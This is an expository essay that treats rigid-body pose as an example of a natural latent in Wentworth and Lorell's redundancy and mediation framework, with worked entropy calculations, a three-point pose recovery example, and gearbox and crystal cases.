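# Rigid-Body Pose as an Example of a Redundantly Encoded Latent

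## Pose, latent variables and redundancy

Two people look at a chair from opposite sides. One sees the front legs and the front of the backrest, and the other sees the rear legs and the back of the backrest, so each sees mostly parts of the chair that the other can't. They still agree on where the chair is and which way it faces.

A chair's *pose* is its position and orientation. In three dimensions a pose takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, though a chair that stays upright on a flat floor varies in only three of them. Moving the chair doesn't change its *geometry*, the arrangement of its parts relative to one another. Its front legs are 40 cm apart in both the kitchen and the hall. Green (2015), in *Structure constancy*, counts translation, rotation and reflection as rigid transformations, which preserve every distance and angle within an object. Pose covers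 only translation and rotation, since moving a chair cannot turn it into its mirror image. The two people need to know the geometry to agree, because someone who sees one rear leg cannot work out the pose from it without knowing the chair's shape.

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to aim at what people want), use this kind of agreement to argue that physical objects are concepts that very different minds would share. Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes that most human concepts summarise the information about a part of the world that matters far away from it, and that a wide range of minds would settle on roughly the same concepts. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates this *natural abstraction hypothesis* from the redundant information hypothesis, a proposal about what such concepts look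 like mathematically. Pose is one of the plainest examples of the redundant information hypothesis.

### Latent variables and entropy

A *part* is any group of the chair's particles treated as a single observed variable. For example, the left front leg is a part whose value is the positions of all its particles. A *patch* is a small, compact part, such as a square centimetre of the seat.

A *latent variable*, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that is not observed directly. The usual example from statistics is intelligence, which psychologists infer from test scores. The pose of a chair is also a latent, even when the chair is in plain view, because people infer it from sensory data, so quickly that it feels like seeing it. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an explainer on Wentworth and Lorell's work, makes the same point about a ball. The viewer gets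 visual and perhaps tactile data, and the viewer's brain constructs the ball from them.

In Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), a latent Λ over observations X is defined by any rule that gives a probability for each value of Λ, for each possible state of X. This definition is permissive enough to include both the pose and the pose together with an unrelated coin flip. Picking out the interesting latents requires further conditions, and stating those conditions requires a measure of uncertainty.

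*Entropy*, H, is the average uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits. If a chair can stand on any of eight marked spots and face any of four walls, and all 32 poses are equally likely, then H(pose) = log₂ 32 = 5 bits. *Conditional entropy*, H(A | B), is the average uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. If the seat is a plain disc, a person who sees only the seat knows where the chair stands but not which of the four walls it faces, so H(pose | seat) = 2 bits. A person who sees only the backrest knows both, so H(pose | backrest) = 0.

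Poses vary continuously, and specifying an exact real number would take infinitely many bits, so the number of bits in a pose depends on the stated precision. For an upright chair in a room four metres square, a precision of one centimetre and one degree gives 400 × 400 × 360 = 57.6 million poses, or about 25.8 bits if all are equally likely. A precision of one millimetre and a tenth of a degree takes about 35.7 bits (own estimates).

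### Redundancy and mediation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, put two conditions on a latent Λ over parts X₁, …, Xₙ.

*Redundancy* is the condition that each part alone is enough to work out Λ. In the exact case every part has its own function that returns Λ. In the approximate case a little uncertainty may remain:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every part } X_i$$

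Because the condition applies to every part, ε cannot go below 2 bits if the disc-shaped seat is one of the parts, however well the legs and the backrest determine the pose. Counting the seat and one leg as a single part fixes this. Wentworth and Lorell's own example is a photograph of a bike divided into small patches. The colour of the bike is redundant insofar as one can read it off any patch.

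*Mediation* is the condition that the parts are statistically independent given Λ. For someone who already knows Λ, a look at one part is no further help in predicting another. Someone who knows the pose and geometry of the chair knows roughly where the left leg is, and the jitter of the atoms in that leg is no guide to the jitter in the backrest. As an equation:

$$P[X, \Lambda] = P[\Lambda]\,\prod_i P[X_i \mid \Lambda]$$

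When this holds only approximately, the error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sides, the average number of bits a forecaster loses by using the right-hand side when the left-hand side is the truth. Mediation holds to within ε if that divergence is at most ε. With two parts, the divergence equals the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the number of bits one part gives about the other once Λ is known. This number rises if somebody raps on the seat, because the legs then vibrate together.

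A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A constant is redundant over any parts, because each part determines it, but it explains none of the correlation between them. The complete atomic state of the left leg trivially mediates between that leg and the backrest, but nobody could reconstruct it from the backrest.

When both conditions hold exactly over two parts, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂), and the parts are independent given that common value. For the chair, this means that the pose computed from the legs must equal the pose computed from the backrest, and that the legs and backrest must be independent given that pose, although real cases only approximate this.

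### Any one part, or all parts but one

The inequality above expresses *strong* redundancy, meaning that any one part suffices. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier posts used *weak* redundancy, which requires only that dropping any one part loses almost nothing. A die of unknown bias shows the difference. After 1000 rolls, any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate of the bias as all 1000, so the bias is weakly redundant over the rolls. It is not strongly redundant, because a single roll gives very little information about the bias. Temperature is strongly redundant in the example from Wentworth and Lorell's *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a bucket of water at equilibrium, where a thermometer gives the same information wherever one puts it.

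The same post includes an example of how far apart the two conditions can be. A normally distributed quantity is measured 24 times, each time with independent noise that has half the standard deviation of the quantity itself. One measurement gives 2.14 bits less information about the quantity than all 24 together, while any 23 give only 0.03 bits less.

The usual fix is to merge many small parts into two or three large ones. For the die, the first 500 rolls can form one part and the last 500 the other, and either half gives a decent estimate of the bias. Merging helps less than one might expect if the latent is an exact real number. In the measurement example, k measurements give ½ log₂(1 + 4k) bits, so 12 of the 24 measurements fall short of the full set by ½ log₂(97/49), or about 0.49 bits (own calculation). More data does not remove this shortfall, because doubling any amount of data narrows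 the estimate by a factor of about √2, which adds log₂ √2 = ½ bit. But as the data grows, that half bit concerns finer and finer digits. At a fixed precision, with enough data, the estimates from the two halves round to different values only when the true value lies close to a rounding boundary.

Excess precision can also damage mediation. *The Math* gives the example of replacing the die's bias with the exact average frequencies over all the rolls. Those frequencies, together with all the rolls but one, determine the remaining roll, so the rolls are no longer independent given the latent. The exact mean position of all the atoms in a chair would have the same defect, while a pose given to the nearest tenth of a millimetre would have it to a negligible degree, if at all.

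The kind of redundancy in a solid body's pose depends on how the body is divided into parts. If the parts are single atoms, the pose is at best weakly redundant. Losing one atom among some 10²⁶ makes no difference, but one atom's position gives only three numbers, too few to determine the six that specify the pose. If the parts are patches or larger pieces, the pose can be strongly redundant.

Some collections of parts have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's example is three flips of a coin of unknown bias. Any strongly redundant variable would have to be readable from one flip, so it could carry at most the one bit in that flip, which the other two flips do not determine. The bias mediates perfectly between the flips, but three flips are far too few to estimate it.

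### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

Suppose that Λ mediates between the parts, and that some other variable Λ′ is redundant over the same parts. Then Λ determines Λ′. This is the main theorem of the 2025 paper, and in its approximate form it reads

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\,\epsilon_{red}$$

where ε_med is the mediation error of Λ and ε_red is the redundancy error of Λ′.

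*The Math* compares Λ to a pipe that carries all the information passing between two parts. One can learn Λ′ at either end, so it must have passed through the pipe, and one can also learn it by inspecting the pipe.

One can also argue by contradiction. Suppose the two parts are the legs and the backrest, and Λ leaves two values of Λ′ open. Given Λ, the legs and the backrest vary independently, so the legs would sometimes fit one value while the backrest fit the other. This contradicts redundancy, which requires both parts to always yield the same Λ′. Hence Λ cannot leave two values open.

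Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams. A commentary post, *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, restates it in the algebra of entropy, and in that algebra the bound for two parts takes only a few steps. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ splits into what X₁ would clear up and what would remain even with X₁ in hand:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda, X_1)$$

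The remainder is at most ε_red, because X₁ alone nearly fixes Λ′. As for the information term, adding X₂ alongside Λ′ can only increase it, and the enlarged term splits in turn:

$$I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_2; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda, X_2)$$

On the right-hand side, I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) is the mediation error. The other term cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains about Λ′ given X₂, which is again at most ε_red. The total bound is therefore ε_med + 2ε_red. The argument needs only two parts, so under strong redundancy the bound does not grow with the number of parts. Under weak redundancy, Wentworth and Lorell's bound does grow with that number, which is their main reason for merging small parts into large ones.

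In their numerical example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1000 times and notes the median, which is whether heads or tails won, then does the same with another 1000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med = 0. The median of one batch is nearly redundant, because someone who has only the other batch is uncertain about it by just 0.058 bits on average, almost all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then gives an upper bound of about 0.12 bits on the uncertainty about the median for someone who knows the bias. If the errors of the two batches are kept separate, the bound falls to 0.058 bits, because Carol can read the median of a batch off that batch with no error. The true value is about 0.04 bits (own calculation, treating the number of heads as normally distributed), so the bound is fairly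 tight here.

A natural latent is both redundant and a mediator. Because it is redundant, every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. Anything that accounts for all the correlation between the legs and the backrest must contain the pose. Examples are the pose plus a list of scratches, and the full atomic state of one leg. Because the natural latent is also a mediator, it determines every redundant variable, so it is the largest redundant variable. For example, "the chair faces the window" can be checked from any suitable part, and it is a function of the pose. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other, and can differ only as a pose in inches differs from one in centimetres. In the approximate case, all of this holds up to a few bits of error, and the theorem bounds that error. Wentworth and Lorell base their argument about translation between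 two minds on the smallest-mediator corollary.

The redundancy condition has a stricter and a looser version. The 2025 paper requires that each part nearly fix the value of the latent. The earlier posts required only that each part give nearly the same information about the latent as all the parts together, so the latent could remain uncertain even to someone who had seen every part. The looser version needed an extra assumption to exclude cases in which Λ and Λ′ share information that is not in the parts. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that an approximate natural latent of the looser kind always implies one of the stricter kind. In an update to the online post of *Natural Latents*, they report a fatal flaw in that proof, and the question is open. For a pose at a stated precision, one can test the stricter condition directly.

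### The gas and the rigid body

The 2025 paper's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, over well-separated chunks of the gas. The paper does not discuss rigid bodies. Wentworth's yearly status report, *The Plan* (2025), also starts with the gas, which is a sensible example because there is a physical reason for mediation. Each collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities, so after a short time only conserved quantities, such as the total energy, remain useful for prediction. This holds for any observer, human or not, who starts with some uncertainty.

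The rigid body is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a physical object. The example dates back to Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), which uses a gear whose rotation one can estimate from any small patch of its metal. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) uses a wooden chair. Approximately rigid bodies also come first in the list of example concepts in *A Test Suite for Concepts*, by a researcher who was learning the theory and wanted cases to check it against. A commenter on *The Plan* objects that a particular rigid body and a kind of thing, such as "tree", are too different to belong under one definition. Pose is a latent of the particular body, so any conclusions it supports about objects need further argument before they can be applied to kinds.

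Redundancy is easier to believe for the solid than for the gas, but mediation is harder to believe. Wentworth and Lorell justify independence between the parts of the chair by saying that a person typically models the small vibrations as roughly independent, though they add that acoustics or heat flow might require a more accurate model. They also warn that nearly every example in the 2024 post has subtleties they pass over, and *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes the hand-waving between the mathematics and the examples. Neither the gear example nor the chair example includes a value for ε_med or ε_red.

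## An ideal rigid body and three of its points

For an ideal rigid body both errors are exactly zero, and the proof takes only a few lines of geometry. A *rigid body* is a collection of N particles in which the distance between any two never changes:

$$|r_i - r_j| = c_{ij} \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

No real solid meets this definition, because atoms vibrate and every material bends a little. Fixed distances also fix the angles, as Cambridge University Press' *Classical Dynamics* points out, because the three sides of a triangle determine its angles. The body therefore moves as one piece.

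### From 3N coordinates to six

A rigid body of N particles has 3N coordinates and N(N − 1)/2 fixed distances between particles. In a body of ten particles, many of these distances follow from the others, so subtracting one degree of freedom for each distance removes too many and gives 30 − 45 = −15.

Northwestern University's *Degrees of Freedom of a Rigid Body* counts the body's degrees of freedom one particle at a time. Particle A can be anywhere, so its position takes three numbers. Particle B must stay a fixed distance from A, so it lies on a sphere around A, and its position there takes two numbers, like latitude and longitude. Particle C must stay at fixed distances from both A and B, so it lies on the circle where two spheres cross, and its position there takes one number. Every later particle has three coordinates and three constraints, its distances to A, B and C, so it adds no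 freedom. The total is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 however many particles there are, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Rigid Body Dynamics* extends the result to continuous bodies.

The count assumes that A, B and C do not lie on one line. The University of Cambridge's *The Motion of Rigid Bodies* gives a dumbbell, two masses joined by a light rod, as a simple example of a rigid body. If the masses are points, a dumbbell has only five degrees of freedom, because turning it about the rod moves neither mass.

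The step about later particles also has a small gap, because a particle's distances to A, B and C generally allow two positions, one on each side of the plane through those points. The particle cannot move from one position to the other without changing its distances on the way, so it still adds no freedom. But a left shoe and its mirror-image right shoe have identical lists of distances, so the known geometry has to include handedness as well.

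### Working out the pose from three particles

Suppose each particle carries a label, so that an observer knows which one is which. The geometry assigns every particle a place p, measured along axes attached to the body. The observer sees the particle at x. The pose is the rotation R and translation t for which

$$x = R\,p + t$$

holds for every particle at once. R is a 3 × 3 matrix with nine entries, but six conditions keep lengths and right angles intact, which leaves three free numbers. The other three are in t.

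Horn (1987), in *Closed-form solution of absolute orientation using unit quaternions*, describes how to find R from three points that are not on a line. The method is to build a set of axes out of the three points, once in the geometry and once in the observed positions, and then compare the two sets. In the geometry:

1. e₁ is the direction from A to B, scaled to length 1.
2. e₂ is the direction from A to C, minus whatever part of it lies along e₁, scaled to length 1.
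3. e₃ = e₁ × e₂, the direction at right angles to both, by the right-hand rule.

The same steps with the observed positions give f₁, f₂ and f₃. Put each set of axes side by side as the columns of a matrix, M_p = [e₁ e₂ e₃] and M_x = [f₁ f₂ f₃]. Then

$$R = M_x M_p^{T}, \qquad t = x_A - R\,p_A$$

Subtracting the equation for A from the equation for B cancels the translation and leaves x_B − x_A = R(p_B − p_A), and the same goes for C. Because a rotation preserves lengths and angles, f₁ = Re₁ and f₂ = Re₂. Because it also preserves handedness, f₃ = Re₃. Together these give M_x = R M_p. The columns of M_p are perpendicular and have length 1, so its inverse is its transpose, and R = M_x M_pᵀ. Any pose that fits A, B and C must satisfy these equations, so only one pose fits. The positions of all the other particles then follow from x = R p + t.

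Here is a body of six particles, with lengths in centimetres.

| Particle | Place in the geometry, p | Observed position, x |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 3) |
| B | (5, 0, 0) | (4, 6, 3) |
| C | (5, 5, 0) | (0, 9, 3) |
| D | (5, 0, 5) | (4, 6, 8) |
| E | (5, 5, 5) | (0, 9, 8) |
| F | (5, 0, 7) | (4, 6, 10) |

One observer sees only A, B and C. In the geometry, the axes built from these particles are the ordinary coordinate axes, so M_p is the identity matrix and R = M_x. In the observed positions, B − A = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so f₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Next, C − A = (−1, 7, 0). Its part along f₁ has length 5, and taking that away leaves (−4, 3, 0), so f₂ = (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The right-hand rule gives f₃ = (0, 0, 1). Hence

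$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad t = (1, 2, 3)$$

which is a turn of about 53° around the vertical axis followed by a shift. The observer can now predict particles that are out of sight. For F, R·(5, 0, 7) + t = (3, 4, 7) + (1, 2, 3) = (4, 6, 10), as in the table.

Another observer sees only D, E and F, none of which the first observer sees, and gets the same pose. In the geometry, E − D points along the y axis and F − D along the z axis, so e₁ = (0, 1, 0), e₂ = (0, 0, 1) and e₃ = (1, 0, 0). In the observed positions, E − D = (−4, 3, 0) and F − D = (0, 0, 2), so f₁ = (−0.8, 0.6, 0), f₂ = (0, 0, 1) and f₃ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Multiplying M_x by the transpose of M_p gives the same R as before. The translation is D's observed position minus R·(5, 0, 5), or (4, 6, 8) − (3, 4, 5) = (1, 2, 3), which is also the same as before.

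Columbia University's *3D Photography* uses this construction to align two scans of a statue taken from different positions. The result is exact only when the measurements have no error. Horn notes that with imperfect measurements, the answer changes if the three points are renumbered, which is one reason to fit noisy points by least squares instead.

### Particles in a row, and mirror images

Fixing the position of one particle removes three of the body's six degrees of freedom, and the body can still rotate in any direction about that particle. Fixing a second particle leaves one degree of freedom, rotation about the line through the two. Fixing more particles on that line does not remove it, because their positions follow from the first two.

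In the example body, B, D and F form such a row. They are observed one above another at (4, 6, 3), (4, 6, 8) and (4, 6, 10), and the body could spin about the vertical line through them without moving any of the three. The construction fails at its second step because F − B lies entirely along e₁, leaving no perpendicular component from which to make e₂. *Estimating 3-D rigid body transformations* (Eggert, Lorusso and Fisher, 1997) compares four standard algorithms for this problem, none of which handles points on a line.

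The choice of parts therefore matters even in an ideal body. Either part gives the pose if the six particles are divided into ABC and DEF, but if they are divided into ACE and BDF, only ACE does, because BDF does not determine the spin. At a precision of one degree, with all angles equally likely, the second division has a redundancy error of log₂ 360, or about 8.5 bits (own calculation).

The positions of three points never rule out a mirror image of the body, because three points always lie in a plane and reflecting the body in that plane does not move them. In the example, the reflection would leave A, B and C where the observer sees them and preserve every distance, but would move D from (4, 6, 8) to (4, 6, −2). MIT OpenCourseWare's *Isometries* (2007) contains a short proof that this is the only alternative. If two candidate answers agree on the directions from A to B and from A to C,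 they can differ only in what they do to the direction perpendicular to both. Since lengths stay the same, they can only keep that direction or reverse it. Reversing it gives a matrix with determinant −1, which is not a rotation because rotations have determinant +1.

The −1 answer is rejected because continuous motion cannot produce it. The determinant of a length-preserving matrix is always +1 or −1, so it cannot change gradually from one to the other. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a body therefore cannot reach its mirror image without the distances between its particles changing on the way. Horn's construction never produces a reflection, because it uses the right-hand rule in both coordinate systems. Eggert and colleagues describe another method that sometimes returns a reflection when the points lie in a plane, and so needs a correction step. A fourth particle outside the plane would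 also rule out the reflection, if the known geometry includes handedness.

### Every triple as a full copy of the pose

Three particles have nine coordinates between them. The body's geometry fixes the three distances between the particles, which leaves six free numbers, as many as the pose has. The pose and the positions of the three particles therefore determine each other, provided the particles don't lie on one line. N particles divide into about N/3 separate triples, so a chair with 10²⁶ atoms, if it were ideally rigid, would contain about 3 × 10²⁵ full copies of its own pose. Avoiding triples that lie on a line is impossible if more than two thirds of the particles are on a single line, but no ordinary solid comes near that fraction.

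With the triples as parts, redundancy holds exactly. Applying the construction above to each triple's places in the geometry gives a function for that triple, and all of these functions return the same pose. Mediation also holds exactly. Given the pose, every particle is at R p + t with probability 1, so the particles' positions are trivially independent.

If the six-particle body can take any of 32 equally likely poses, like the chair in the earlier example, then ABC and DEF each carry 5 bits, and together they still carry 5 bits rather than 10. Learning ABC therefore gives 5 bits about DEF to someone who doesn't know the pose, but none to someone who already does.

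Pose is an unusual natural latent because it discards nothing. Together with the geometry, the pose of an ideal body gives the position of every particle, whereas temperature leaves out almost everything about a gas. Given the geometry, the pose, the nine coordinates of ABC and the full list of 3N coordinates all determine one another, so all three are natural latents over the triples. Six numbers and 3N numbers therefore satisfy the two conditions equally well, and six are enough only because the geometry is already known.

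In *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Wentworth and Lorell introduce natural latents with two pictures. Alice draws green and purple lines and sends Bob a copy of only the green ones, and Bob adds his own purple lines. The green lines are the natural latent because they appear in both pictures and because the purple lines in one picture give no information about those in the other. An ideal rigid body is like a pair of pictures with no purple lines. It is a strong example of redundancy but hardly tests mediation, which is nontrivial only when the particles have some motion of their own.

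If the possible poses form a continuum, mediation requires the pose to be exact to the last digit. Suppose someone rounds it to a tenth of a millimetre. All the triples still share the digits that the rounding removed, so anyone who looks at ABC learns more about DEF than the rounded pose alone provides, and mediation fails. In a real solid, rounding does little harm only insofar as the separate jitter of the parts hides those digits.

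### What the observer has to know already

The proof uses the geometry at every step. Someone who knows the shape of the triangle ABC, but not where D, E and F are relative to it, can work out how ABC has moved but can't predict where D, E and F are. For N particles the geometry takes 3N − 6 numbers, so the description of the six-particle body shrinks from 18 numbers to six only for an observer who has learned the other 12. Learning them is worthwhile if the body moves often, since the 12 stay the same and only the six change. Wentworth and Lorell state this assumption when they write that one part's position and orientation give those of the other parts "along with the chair's geometry". They also allow latents that are natural only given some background information, but warn that the choice of background can matter.

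Many objects look the same after certain rotations. Brégier, Devernay and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the Pose of any 3D Rigid Object and an Associated Distance*, therefore define a pose as a distinguishable static state of the object, and identify it with the set of all pairs (R, t) that produce that state. The set has one member for their bunny model, three for a rocket, and infinitely many for a candlestick, which looks the same when turned by any angle about its axis. The candlestick's pose takes five numbers to describe instead of six, and a plain ball's takes three.

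Sethna (1992), in *Order Parameters, Broken Symmetry, and Topology*, lists the rotations that leave a cube looking the same: nine about axes through the faces, eight about axes through the corners and six about axes through the edges. With the case of no rotation, there are 24, so the pose of a plain cube contains about 4.6 (log₂ 24) fewer bits than the pose of a cube with a different mark on every face (own calculation).

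Marking particles can remove a symmetry because symmetry depends on what an observer can tell apart. If every particle has a label, each of the 24 rotations except the trivial one visibly moves some particle, so it is no longer a symmetry. Using labels takes information, however. Picking out one triple among 3 × 10²⁵ takes about 85 bits, more than twice the 35.7 bits in the pose of an upright chair at a precision of one millimetre and a tenth of a degree (own estimate). The mathematics of natural latents doesn't count this information, because X₁ and X₂ are separate variables from the start, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that two agents can agree on how to divide the world into them. The parts of a chair usually don't need labels, because people can tell a leg from a backrest by its shape.

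In a perfect crystal, shape gives far less help. The atoms are identical and sit in a repeating pattern, or lattice, so a patch from the middle looks just like its neighbour. Sethna describes the consequence for a square crystal in two dimensions. To measure how far the crystal has moved, one compares each real atom with its place in an ideal lattice, but any of the ideal places could be the right one. The displacement u is therefore defined only up to whole lattice steps of length a:

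$$u \equiv u + m a\,\hat{x} + n a\,\hat{y}$$

where m and n are any whole numbers. In three dimensions, according to *Disclinations, dislocations and continuous defects* (2007), the distinguishable positions of a perfect crystal form a three-dimensional torus, a space in which one lattice step in any of three directions leads back to the start.

An interior patch thus fixes the fine digits of the position but not the coarse ones. For example, an observer might already know the position of a cubic crystal to within a millimetre in each direction. If the lattice step is 0.3 nanometres, about 3.3 million steps fit into each millimetre, so even after observing the patch perfectly, the observer still lacks about 21.7 bits per direction, or 65 bits in all (own estimate). The orientation also remains uncertain among the 24 rotations of the cube.

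A patch of a cube-shaped crystal that includes part of one flat face fixes the crystal's position perpendicular to that face, but leaves its position along the face uncertain by whole lattice steps. A patch on an edge fixes the position in two directions, and a patch at a corner fixes it in all three. A corner patch therefore gives the crystal's full pose, up to the cube's own symmetries. If the parts are small patches of a perfect cube, only the eight corner patches are each enough to determine the pose in this way.

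Defects inside the crystal can also serve as landmarks. If a patch contains enough missing or foreign atoms at known places to distinguish it from every other patch, it gives the pose. The atoms in glass have no repeating pattern, so a patch of reasonable size has an arrangement found nowhere else in the piece. An observer who knew the whole geometry could recognise the patch without labels.

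## A gear turning in a gearbox

The atoms of a steel gear jitter constantly, unlike the particles of an ideal rigid body, which move only with the body as a whole. Wentworth uses a gear turning in a gearbox to argue that this jitter stops mattering a short distance away. The latent in his example is the gear's rotation speed, which is not part of its pose. A small patch of metal gives much less information about the speed than about the pose.

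### One number for a chunk of metal

In an essay written before he described abstraction as redundancy, Wentworth asked why people think of a gearbox as a set of gears, when they could treat the whole box as one component or model every atom in it. His answer starts with a small chunk of metal containing n atoms, whose velocities take 3n numbers to describe. Those numbers help to predict the atoms right next to the chunk, because neighbouring atoms push on each other, but apart from their average they are almost no help with atoms on the far side of the gear. The average gives the gear's rotation speed, which an observer can use to predict the average motion of every other chunk, so one number summarises everything in the chunk that matters for distant chunks.

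Wentworth extended the argument to solid objects such as hammers, plates and rocks. These can move around as well as turn, so the summary grows to twelve numbers describing the object's pose and motion. In AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, he uses a water bottle as an example. The host, Daniel Filan, points out that the lid may be open or closed, and Wentworth agrees that this takes a few more numbers. He also accepts that the summary answers only some questions, and not, for example, what sound an object makes when struck.

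In the same interview, Wentworth describes the rotation speed as information localised to the gear, just as a television signal beamed from a house is localised to a cone of air. In a working gearbox, the information spreads beyond a single gear. If a gear with 20 teeth drives a gear with 40, the second turns at half the speed of the first, so a patch of either one gives the speed of both. Over patches taken from the whole gearbox, the redundant variable is a single speed for the whole train of gears, and this redundancy gives no reason to treat each gear as a separate object. Wentworth separated them because of what happens when the gearbox breaks. If a hammer blow breaks the middle gear, gears on the same side of the break still turn together, so someone who has modelled the box gear by gear can keep most of the model.

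A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* commented that a gear's redundancy also makes it useful, since nobody has to push every atom to turn it.

### Information at a distance

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* gives a general argument for why so little of the information in a chunk travels far from it. The name comes from the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. In the gear, nested layers of metal around the chunk correspond to the players. Atoms interact only with their neighbours, so any effect the chunk has on the outside must pass through every layer.

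Each layer gets its information about the chunk from the layer before it, so the mutual information between the chunk and the nth layer, Bₙ, can only fall or stay the same as n grows. It cannot fall below zero, so it must level off, and from there on each layer passes the remaining information to the next with almost no loss. Wentworth proves that lossless passing requires a quantity that one can compute from either layer with the same result:

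$$f_n(B_n) = f_{n+1}(B_{n+1})$$

Exact redundancy over two parts requires the rotation speed computed from one layer of the gear to equal the speed computed from the next.

Real layers agree only approximately, so for them the argument depends on averaging. Suppose n independent errors each have standard deviation σ. The variance (the standard deviation squared) of their sum is nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n, so the standard deviation of the average is σ/√n. Averaging 100 measurements therefore makes the error ten times smaller.

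In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two copies of a piece of string, each with an independent error of about 1 mm, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each copy, and so on. No single string reliably records the original length, but the average length changes less with each generation. The average of the first generation's two strings is off by 1/√2 mm, and the next generation's four strings shift it by a further 1/√4 mm. Variances add, and ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, so the average stays within about 1 mm of the original length, however many generations there are. With only one copy per generation, the error after k generations would be √k mm, which grows without limit.

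A commenter on the post finds the mathematics close to tautological. It shows that an observer's uncertainty about the original message eventually settles, but it gives no method for finding the quantity that survives. That description is fair. For the gear, the answer comes from physics, because every part of a rigid piece of metal has to turn at the same rate.

### Discarding a patch and drawing it again

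In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth approached the same idea from another side. Weakly redundant information survives the loss of any one part, so he proposed to keep discarding parts and see what remains. For a gear divided into N patches, the procedure is:

1. Record the state of every patch, X₁, …, X_N, meaning the positions and velocities of its atoms.
2. Pick one patch at random and discard its state.
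3. Draw a new state for that patch from the probability distribution given all the other patches.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then check what the final states still reveal about the original ones.

Suppose the rim of the gear is moving at 5 m/s. In each patch of the rim, the atoms' velocities average about 5 m/s, plus jitter. If one patch's state is erased, the speed can still be inferred from the other patches, so the state that replaces it must have roughly the same average. Its jitter is new, though the atoms at the patch's borders influence it somewhat. After enough rounds of replacement, no atom has anything like its original velocity, but the rim is still moving at 5 m/s.

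Any information that the other patches store imperfectly is gradually lost. Wentworth illustrates this with a coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, each can be redrawn from the other forever without losing the result. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a 10% chance of switching heads and tails. After 20 redraws, the newest value agrees with the original record only 50.6% of the time, which is hardly better than chance (own calculation).

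Rotation speed is in between these two cases, as his example of a measured stick shows. Someone measures a stick N times, each time with an independent error of standard deviation σ. One round of the procedure redraws the length given the measurements, then all the measurements given the length. By the √n rule, the first step moves the length by about σ/√N from the old average, and the second moves the new average by about σ/√N again. The two shifts combine to σ√(2/N), and over T rounds they build up as a random walk:

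$$\text{drift} \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2T}{N}}$$

With 10,000 measurements and an error of 1 mm each, the average drifts by 0.1 mm in 50 rounds. After 5,000 rounds it has drifted by 1 mm, as much as the error of a single measurement. More measurements slow the drift, but no finite number stops it. Wentworth therefore works with infinitely many variables, and he acknowledges that the result then depends on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds goes to infinity first.

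Chan, Lang and Jenner's *Natural Abstractions* identifies the procedure as essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard way of drawing samples from a complicated distribution. Statisticians who use it want a short mixing time, which is how long the sampler takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. Wentworth instead looks for the redundant information that makes the mixing time long.

Wentworth and Lorell later dropped the infinite repetition. In *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, they redraw each part once, given the original states of the others, and use the set of redrawn parts as the latent. For the gear, this would be a second gear with the same rotation speed and fresh jitter. This method doesn't require guessing the latent beforehand. In their test with 24 noisy measurements, the redrawn set left only 0.001 bits of correlation between the measurements unexplained.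 A single measurement fell 2.13 bits short of determining what all 24 reveal about the redrawn set, almost the same shortfall as for the quantity being measured. They also prove that if three or more parts have a latent with small errors, the redrawn set has a redundancy error of at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red.

### Independence of distant patches

The main claim of the 2022 post concerns mediation. Let F be everything that survives the redrawing. Then, for a sequence of nested layers,

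$$I(B_1; B_n \mid F) \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

so distant parts of the gear are independent given F. Wentworth's argument has two steps. He first argues that interactions stay local once F is known, which means that the leftover rattling in one chunk of metal affects distant chunks only by way of the chunks between them. He then applies the Telephone Theorem to that leftover rattling. Only perfectly conserved information could get far, and F already contains all of it.

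To conclude that distant patches are independent given the rotation speed, he has to assume that no other information survives across that distance, but information about temperature does. The atoms of a hot gear jitter more everywhere, so someone who knows the speed but not the temperature can look at one patch and learn how strongly the atoms jitter in another. Wentworth had asked readers of his earlier essay how temperature fits into the gearbox. The simplest answer is to include it in F, along with anything else that is uniform through the metal, such as its composition.

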